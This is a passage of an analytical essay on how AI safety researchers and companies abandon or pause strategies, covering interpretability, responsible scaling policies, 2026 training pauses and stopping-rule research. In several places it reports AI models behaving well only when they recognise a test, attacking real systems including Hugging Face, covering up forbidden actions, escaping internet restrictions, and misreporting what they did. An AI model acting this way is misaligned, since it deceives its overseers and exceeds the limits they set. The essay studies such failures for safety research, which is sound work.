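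The method had some early success in 2023 with an artificially simple model of 512 neurons, in which one feature seemed to represent God. The field then received tens of millions of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Amodei wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" that people could understand how AI works inside before it became overwhelmingly powerful. But different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features were vaguer than they had first seemed. One that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

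Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations with a given number of features. The team found better designs by this measure, but it did not know how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried the method on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available, which adds up a model's activations using weights fitted to labelled examples. They used 4,046 prompts for training. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new tricks for disguising harmful requests and new requests that only looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

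The team had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one of the autoencoder's features could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's approximation than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost information relevant to the task.

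Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets. The researchers then removed these differences, which may have helped the linear probe too.

In March 2025 the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It said its own result would not have been enough to justify this, but other researchers had found similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several tasks on which sparse autoencoders at first looked promising, and got similar results with simpler tools. A post about the same work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls these results "substantially more negative" than those posted a few months earlier.

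Two of the Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on that paper, so the two results are not fully independent. But both men had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and had little reason to exaggerate the method's faults. More evidence came after the decision, when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known in advance.

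In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, partly because progress had been disappointing. It would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress with practical tests. It would try the simplest methods first, and after about two weeks of open-ended exploration it would look for a way to test what it had found.

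When Anthropic checked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity connected with this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0 to about 8 percent. The researchers found the best pattern by comparing one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not find a better one.

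Google DeepMind thought that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders and ambitious reverse-engineering, and that one more researcher would usually do more good elsewhere. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and it did not ask everyone to stop ambitious reverse-engineering. By this report's definitions, its verdict was "ineffective" at most.

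### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the leading supporter of the ambitious approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year it had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

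Most of Lindsey's reasons were about urgent needs. Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less reliable, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier.

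So Anthropic might have made the same change even if its old research had been going well. Lindsey's team had already worked on the Sonnet 4.5 problem in 2025, before Google DeepMind used it as an example, so the two companies probably influenced each other.

### Was it too early to give up on full explanations?

Some people think these teams are making a mistake. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking which research will have the most impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had thought of them. Google DeepMind replies that curiosity can be very effective, but that researchers easily fool themselves without a practical test. Its own work on sparse autoencoders supports this, since the team learned little about whether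 the autoencoders were useful until it tried to use them.

A more specific challenge came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit in an image model that became the standard example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says they misread it. In his view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things respond to one thing and its offshoots. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, for example, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting pointed shapes and ignored a dobermann's face.

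Cammarata gave the old image model some ordinary design improvements and retrained it without changing its size or its data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the improved version 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. He also studied Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting each neuron's two directions of activity separately. He estimated that about 90 percent of these "poles" had one main job and that he could not yet explain 2 to 4 percent.

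If Cammarata is right, Google DeepMind was even more justified in dropping sparse autoencoders, because they are designed to untangle features that mostly aren't tangled. But it may have given up on complete reverse-engineering too soon. Researchers would then have rejected a goal because their method for reaching it was poor, much as many women gave up hormone therapy altogether after a clinical trial of one combined pill.

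Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. He also doubted that anyone could be sure they had the complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

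The headline numbers also exaggerate the progress. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and some readers compared that with the 90 percent for Qwen. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these figures come from different models and different measures. When Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. That is still a large improvement, but he calls his essay a working hypothesis and has yet to publish the technical paper. His employer, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February, also benefits from optimism about interpretability.

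Cammarata too once walked away from interpretability, and has said he was "pessimistic" about its future when he left, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. His return shows one benefit of letting each team decide when to abandon a strategy, since Google DeepMind could stop without preventing Goodfire from checking whether it should have.

Lindsey announced Anthropic's change seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, but most of the shift had happened before the essay. A company that needs to know why its model attacked a real computer system also has reasons to prefer quick methods, even if a complete explanation is eventually possible.

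### Agendas that faded and people who left

Lawrence Chan's *Have we already lost?* lists other ambitious research agendas that had not "paid off in a massive way" by April 2026. The Alignment Research Center tried to extract information that AI systems had learned, even when people could not check it, and to develop mathematical arguments for predicting a network's behaviour without a full proof. Other researchers used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a network's abilities form during training. A third group wanted to build "AI scientists" that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

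The strategies on Chan's list have been disappointing, but work continues on all of them. The last has gained support since then, because Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, which Canada and Germany now fund, takes that approach.

Some people have left because they think the problem is becoming easier. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks current methods will be enough. Models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and he expects progress to be smooth enough that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure.

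A month later, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fell by a factor of about 12, which is almost as large a change as four independent signs of the kind that Ana and Ben saw would produce.

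Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt also expect the hardest problems to appear when models become much more capable than people. The attack on Hugging Face later in 2026 fits both views, since it was a serious alignment failure and people survived it and could study it.

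If the optimists are wrong, their departures will have deprived the field of useful work. They claimed that the world no longer needed this work, not that it did harm.

### Easier to find useless than harmful

| What they gave up | Why they had believed in it | What changed their minds | Who decided | When | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: building superhuman AI quickly | Greater intelligence would bring greater morality | Yudkowsky's own reasoning | MIRI's founder | 2000 to about 2003 | Alignment research |
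| MIRI: new foundations for AI | They might be easier to align than ordinary neural networks | Slow progress before a deadline | MIRI's leaders | 2017 to 2020 | Nothing at first, then policy and communication from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind: sparse autoencoders as a priority | They might make any model readable | Simpler tools did better on practical tasks | The team | Mainly 2024, to March 2025 | Practical problems and simple methods |
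| Anthropic: full explanation as the main aim | People could understand AI before it became too powerful | Urgent safety problems and the difficulty of the task | The team | Until 2026 | Monitoring and investigating models |
| Garriga-Alonso: speculative alignment work | Researchers might have only one chance to get alignment right | Models picked up human values and progress was gradual | One researcher | Until December 2025 | He left his job |

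Apart from MIRI's first change, nobody in the table abandoned a strategy because of evidence that it increased the risk from AI. That could be because none of the other strategies increased it, or because it is much easier to show that a strategy is useless than that it is harmful. Google DeepMind could compare a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe on the same prompts, but it had no similar way to test whether a line of research had made catastrophe more likely. Even where critics allege harm, as with RLHF, hardly any of the researchers who left gave that as their reason.

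The groups in the table also lost fairly little by abandoning their strategies. Google DeepMind's researchers kept their jobs, used the same skills on new problems, and could publish their negative results as a contribution to the field. MIRI gave up more, since it lost staff and went more than two years without a new main plan, but it kept its reputation for taking the danger seriously. It would be harder for researchers to announce that their own work had brought catastrophe closer.

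One person, organisation or team also made each decision without needing anyone else's agreement. Acting alone is enough when a strategy is merely useless, because those who stop can do something better and those who carry on waste only their own time. If a strategy is harmful, the people who carry on can keep doing damage, so those who stop also have to persuade the others to stop. Google DeepMind did call on other researchers to join its pragmatic approach, but it told them that ambitious reverse-engineering was still a reasonable bet for some people.

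## Would stopping rules set in advance work?

MIRI and Google DeepMind dropped research programmes when their leaders lost confidence in them. Leaders who stay confident too long need another reason to stop, and a kill criterion can provide one. With a kill criterion, people agree in advance to stop a project if a specified condition holds on a set date.

A complete stopping rule specifies a measure, a threshold, a date, a decision-maker and a consequence. Supporters can always wait for one more result if there is no date, and everyone can assume that somebody else is watching if no decision-maker is named. A funder who promises to "reconsider if the work seems harmful" has supplied only a vague measure. A complete promise could say that on 1 January 2028 a named outsider will count how many of five companies use the method in their products, and that the funder will make no new grants for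 it if the count is four or more.

### How a clinical trial stops early

The heart drug trial CAST and the Women's Health Initiative both stopped treatments early because independent boards were watching the results. Before such a trial begins, the investigators choose which outcomes to measure, decide how often the board will review them and set a boundary that would justify stopping. The board then sees how each group is doing, while the doctors treating the patients usually do not.

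The boundary has to be stricter than an ordinary statistical test because each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the investigators accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. With one look they will be wrong 5 percent of the time, but with five evenly spaced looks the figure rises to about 14 percent, and with ten to about 19 percent.

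Two common designs bring the total chance of a false positive over five looks back down to 5 percent. The table shows how unlikely a difference would have to be by chance alone for the trial to stop at each look.

| Look | Pocock design | O'Brien–Fleming design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Fifth | 1.6% | 4.1% |

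The O'Brien–Fleming design makes it very hard to stop a trial at the first look at the data, when a few bad outcomes due to chance could be misleading, and leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one.

Trials can also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, as the Women's Health Initiative did. Even with this well-designed rule, its board had to use some judgment. It considered the breast cancer boundary alongside an index that combined the main harms and benefits, and recommended stopping when both indicated harm.

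A safety strategy has no placebo group, so nobody can calculate a stopping boundary for it this way. People can still write a rule early, give the results to someone without a stake in the strategy, demand less proof of harm than of benefit, and limit how often they review the results. Fewer reviews help because a harmless strategy that people judge every month will sometimes look harmful, and in AI safety each new model or resignation starts another argument about whether some strategy has failed.

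### When people set their own limits

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment showed that people put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. He later looked for ways to prevent this, and Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several in *Deescalation Strategies*. The table is based on the summary by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

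| What the experimenters did | Effect on commitment after bad news |
|---|---|
| Had people set minimum targets that would change the policy if missed | Reduced it |
| Made a bad outcome less threatening to them | Reduced it |
| Told them they would be judged on how they decided | Reduced it |
| Had them list the pros and cons of every option | Did not clearly reduce it |
| Told them that their decisions revealed their ability | Did not clearly reduce it |
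| Told them they would be judged on how their first investment turned out | Increased it |

Minimum targets worked, but so did two techniques that did not involve targets. People found it easier to stop when it did not make them look foolish. A funder who sets a stopping rule and then treats everyone who meets it as a failure may therefore lose much of the benefit.

Later experiments were less encouraging about limits people set for themselves. Boulding and colleagues (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to continue a failing new product. Executives who had written their own stopping rule at launch were still strongly inclined to continue. A rule from someone else worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still, but nothing the researchers tried fully removed the bias toward continuing.

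Boulding and colleagues say their result differed from the 1992 result because it is hard to write an accurate rule for a complex situation. They also found that managers distorted new information to make the launch look more successful than it was. An AI safety strategy is at least as complex as a product launch, so a rule written by its supporters would probably have the same weakness.

Competition makes it harder to stop. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* (Hafenbrädl and Woike, 2018) used versions of the dollar auction, in which the runner-up also has to pay. Someone about to lose €9 therefore has a reason to bid €10 for a €10 prize, and then €11. Most people, including experienced managers, ended up paying more than the prize was worth. In three experiments with 1,229 participants, deciding beforehand when to drop out did not help. People did better if they had already played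 a similar game or had learned what happened to others who played it.

The likely explanation is that calm people cannot predict how they will feel in the middle of a contest. Executives who promise to stop if their models become dangerous may be sincere and still not foresee how it will feel to watch a competitor overtake them.

Pala and colleagues raise a different objection, that a fixed stopping condition discourages people from working out why a project is failing. They asked students to invest up to €1 million in a supermarket's strategy, then told them the strategy was doing badly. In the second round, students who received no help invested an average of about €624,000, while those who saw a diagram of how the main factors affected one another invested about €433,000. Students who saw a plain list of the factors invested about €489,000, though that reduction could more easily be due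 to chance. People who set a kill criterion for a safety strategy could also draw such a diagram, and use it to look for the fault if the criterion is met.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Responsible scaling policies are the AI industry's own trial of stopping rules. The original proposal, as Lawrence Chan quotes it in *Have we already lost?*, was that companies should expect to "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities". Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

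Anthropic's policy had most of the parts of a kill criterion. Staff tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. If a model reached a set level, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

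The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how this changed.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Capability levels, each with required safeguards, and a pause if the safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards stayed. One threshold, for AI that can copy itself and survive without help, became a prompt for more tests. A general argument that a model was far from the thresholds replaced preset tests. |
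| 3.0, February 2026 | Separate plans for Anthropic and for the whole industry, with no unconditional promise to pause |

Anthropic justified the last change by arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

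Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay, both about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless company, the situation many people in the community fear most.

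Anthropic (2026) also wrote, in announcing the new version, that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

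In May 2025 Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by turning on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The policy therefore made Anthropic take on a burden when it could not rule out danger, but the company could do so without stopping. It expected that higher levels might require defences against the most capable state hackers, which one expert report called "currently not possible".

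### What the critics answered

Holden Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) gave a more detailed defence. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and wrote that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. He had wanted the policies to push companies to improve their safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

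Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can do harm. Staff may spend their time meeting the letter of a rule they no longer find sensible, and unreasonable demands can turn colleagues against safety in general. He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk. He saw no way to meet the next level's requirements in the time likely to be available without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something equivalent, so everyone assessing a new model knew how much depended on the result. Boulding and colleagues found a similar distortion among executives, whose reading of sales figures shifted to suit the decision they preferred.

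In its original post on the subject, METR had anticipated the problem of one company pausing alone. It suggested that a company could keep going if others' progress was too dangerous, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic made no such declaration in February. Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from existing AI was high, and Anthropic said it would rather change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels than define them so loosely that it could easily comply.

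Commenters on Karnofsky's post were mostly concerned with what Anthropic had led people to believe. One recalled more than a dozen times when its employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast, like Ulysses. This commenter thought the text read as unconditional, though Anthropic could have written from the start that the promise depended on its competitors. The commenter also argued that if a company can change a commitment whenever its leaders disagree with it, whether it pauses really depends on whether its leaders want to.

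Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But the company had always been able to revise the policy, and he had expected large changes to such a new idea. Another commenter said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed that this was partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. Someone else pointed out that he is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he stands to gain financially when the company sells shares. This doesn't refute his argument, but someone in his position would not be allowed to help rewrite the stopping boundary in a trial.

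The two sides also disagreed about politics. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused alone, without convincing evidence of danger, would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. A critic answered that political will depends partly on what AI companies' leaders say, and that Anthropic should have announced that competition was forcing it to give up something good for human survival. Dario Amodei came closer to making such an appeal in September 2026, when he called for the whole industry to slow down and several of his rivals agreed. But by then the attack on Hugging Face had provided the kind of evidence Karnofsky thought was missing, so the episode does not show what the same appeal would have achieved in February.

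Promoting these policies was itself a safety strategy. One critic estimated that about 60 percent of the community's talent and funding had gone into plans that combined evaluations with conditional commitments, though others thought this overstated. At least one participant in the discussion who had disagreed with the critic about the policies now thought the critic's view had "aged better" and planned to write about having been wrong. Karnofsky drew almost the opposite lesson, that the lack of political support was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause.

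Anthropic's policy has led the company to improve its safeguards. But it did badly as a stopping rule, because the tests could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold and the people it was meant to stop could rewrite it. Nobody has shown that keeping the old promise would have made the world safer, and Anthropic's argument about careless competitors may be right. Still, a rule cannot stop people from pursuing a strategy they believe in if they can drop the rule once it becomes burdensome.

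### The stops of 2026

AI companies stopped several things in 2026. OpenAI described the first case in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

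OpenAI also introduced a rule that is very close to a kill criterion. Automated systems monitor what models do with tools during training. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas under Anthropic's thresholds it led to stricter safeguards while development continued. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

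In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

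Shelving a finished model cost OpenAI revenue. But the company hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later products, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up. That would have been a small kill criterion with a date and an exception for competitors.

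On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

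Karnofsky doubted that one company could achieve much by pausing alone, and this delay gives little reason to think otherwise, since Anthropic's competitors were free to carry on. The delay could still help if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses in its security.

OpenAI had already partly reversed the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called a full safety case an aspiration. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

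All these decisions stopped a model, a training run or a release, and none was about whether safety-minded people should be building frontier models at all. A company can be good at halting dangerous experiments and still follow a strategy that raises the overall risk, because each halted experiment makes the next one more acceptable to its staff and the public. A defender could reply that a strategy that produces such halts is working. People would need a criterion for judging the strategy itself to choose between these views.

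### A draft rule for placing researchers in companies

Critics of sending safety researchers to frontier AI companies think the researchers mostly help build more capable models. The following rule is meant to detect whether this is happening.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Measure | How much of the placed researchers' time went into work that mainly made products more capable, and whether objections from safety staff delayed, changed or cancelled any training run or release |
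| Threshold | More than half of their time, and no such case in the past year |
| Date | 1 December each year, from 2027 |
| Decision-maker | Three people with no shares in the companies, no income from them and no close ties to their staff |
| Consequence | Funders and career advisers stop sending people to that company, help those who want to leave, and publish the reasons |

Although the measure cannot show that the risk has risen, it can show that a company is using safety researchers to improve its products while ignoring their warnings. If the critics are right, this is how the strategy would do harm. Funders and advisers are responsible for the consequence because they can carry it out. But they can't make anyone resign, so well-paid researchers may stay.

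OpenAI would probably have passed in 2026, because it shelved a model over safety concerns and passing half of the test is enough. But Altman's remark suggests that the company might have dropped the model anyway for commercial reasons, and then the case would not count. The three decision-makers would have to ask who raised the objections, when, and what the company had planned before. Much of the evidence would be confidential, so they could only judge companies that let them see it. Treating a refusal as a failed test would be sensible, since a company could otherwise escape the rule by withholding evidence.

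### How often the rule would be wrong

Suppose, with invented figures, that a strategy has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, and that the stopping rule trips in 60 percent of years if the strategy is harmful and in 15 percent if it is not. Out of 1,000 such strategies, 300 would be harmful, and 180 of those would trip the rule in the first year. Of the 700 harmless ones, 105 would also trip it. So 180 of the 285 strategies that tripped the rule, or about 63 percent, would be harmful.

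Stopping after one trip would therefore be a mistake more than a third of the time. If the decision-makers waited for the rule to trip two years running, they would stop 108 harmful strategies and about 16 harmless ones, so the probability that a stopped strategy was harmful would rise to about 87 percent. But 192 of the 300 harmful strategies, or 64 percent, would continue after those two years.

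The errors also build up over time, as they do in a trial whose results are checked repeatedly. Here is what would happen over five yearly checks.

| | Stop after one trip | Stop after two trips in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful strategies that the rule catches | 99% | 74% |
| Harmless strategies that the rule ends | 56% | 8% |
| Average wait before the rule catches a harmful strategy, if the checks continue | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |

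A rule that seems fairly reliable in any one year would end more than half of all harmless strategies within five years. The slower rule avoids most of these mistakes, but its average wait of more than four years may be too long to help if AI becomes very dangerous by 2028 or 2029.

The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If ending a harmless strategy and continuing a harmful one are equally bad, people should stop once the probability of harm exceeds 50 percent, and one trip is enough. If ending a harmless strategy is four times as bad, they should stop at 80 percent and wait for the second trip. If continuing a harmful one is three times as bad, they should stop at 25 percent, so they should not have started a strategy with a 30 percent chance of harm. Setting a kill criterion won't resolve disagreement about how bad each mistake is, but it requires people to state their position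 before they know the result.

If one year passes without triggering the stopping rule, the probability of harm falls from 30 to about 17 percent, so critics who accept the rule also have to accept that its results can weaken their case.

These calculations assume that one year's result has no influence on the next, which is unlikely. If the rule trips wrongly because the decision-makers misunderstand the researchers' work, they may well misunderstand it again. Suppose that a harmless strategy that has tripped once has a 50 percent chance of tripping again, and a harmful one has an 80 percent chance. Two trips in a row would then raise the probability of harm to only about 73 percent, not 87. Nobody knows the true rates, which is a more serious problem. A trial's statisticians can calculate how often chance will produce a misleading result, but there is no record of past strategies known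 to be harmful or harmless to test this rule on.

### Cheating, moved thresholds and stopping too soon

Once a company knows the rule, it can arrange to pass. It could cancel a minor model every autumn and credit the safety team, or change researchers' job titles so that product work counts as safety. To make this harder, the decision-makers could look at a different sample of projects each year, interview researchers without their managers, and keep some measures private. But the more they rely on their own judgment, the easier it becomes for supporters of the strategy to call an unwelcome verdict arbitrary.

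People can also defeat a rule by changing it, though some changes are honest improvements. When Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying AI into a prompt for more tests, it explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered needed the stricter safeguards. It may well have been right, since it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more. Anthropic also publishes every change and requires its board to approve it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or finds its old rule inconvenient, especially when the changes mostly loosen the rule.

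Supporters of a strategy could reduce this problem by agreeing that any change to the stopping rule takes effect only after the next check, so that the strategy is judged at least once under the rule they originally accepted. If the new rule is better, a year's delay does fairly little harm, unless the old rule would lead to a plainly stupid decision. For that case, they could give the decision-makers, but nobody who works on the strategy, the power to suspend the old rule.

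A stopping rule can also end something useful. If Anthropic had stopped development in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the biological risk was low, it would still have been waiting nine months later. Karnofsky reports that even after a well-resourced randomised trial there was no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Safety researchers in a company might likewise have little visible influence for three years and then prevent a disaster in the fourth. They would not have had that chance if the community had sent nobody during those three years.

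Funders could limit the damage from a false alarm by responding in stages. The first time a stopping rule is triggered, they could stop sending new people to the company, and the second time they could start paying researchers to leave. A false alarm would then mean losing a year of recruitment, whereas positions inside a company may be impossible to regain once other people fill them.

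## Would adversarial review or different decision-makers work?

Somebody has to apply a stopping rule, and people who chose a strategy will probably interpret the evidence in its favour. One remedy is adversarial review, in which the strategy is assessed by people who believe it fails or are assigned to show that it does. Another is to give the decision to somebody else. Researchers have tested both, mostly outside AI, and some of the best evidence comes from banks.

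### Playing devil's advocate and meaning it

Many organisations ask a member to play devil's advocate by arguing against a plan, whatever they privately think of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works and began testing it at Berkeley in 1998, according to Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, and all initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received were scripted, and two of the other members always seemed to agree with the participant. In some groups the third argued for much more money, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases.

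Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether people discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what the advocate really thinks. It used three kinds of advocate. The group did not know the first one's opinion, knew that the second privately agreed with the majority, and knew that the third believed the arguments. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. Only a sincere dissenter led them to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The third advocate held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, so being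 asked to play the part was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

Dissenters can help even when they are wrong. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) gave groups problems whose best answer they could find only by pooling facts that different members knew. Groups whose members agreed beforehand hardly ever found it. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even if nobody had started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. This is encouraging for AI safety, where the critics of a strategy may be as mistaken as its supporters.

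*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) came closer to testing whether dissent makes groups stop, rather than only think more broadly. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Escalation fell when members had disagreed beforehand and the group also appointed a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may therefore still be useful for making a group discuss disagreements it already has.

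A funder reviewing its support for frontier AI companies could therefore invite someone who has publicly opposed that support, such as Yoshua Bengio, and give them a formal place in the meeting. Asking a grantmaker to imagine Bengio's objections would probably do less, and might even make the other grantmakers more confident in their existing view.

But a group can listen to a sincere critic and change nothing. The Catholic Church used a devil's advocate from 1587 to 1983 to argue against proposed saints. After abolishing the position, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard him out and decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth guesses that Hitchens improved the scrutiny of the evidence. A critic of a safety strategy would have more influence with a vote on whether to renew the grants, or at least the right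 to publish a dissent.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran one on AI in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it.

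The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had suggested the worried participants, who were experts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and by video, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

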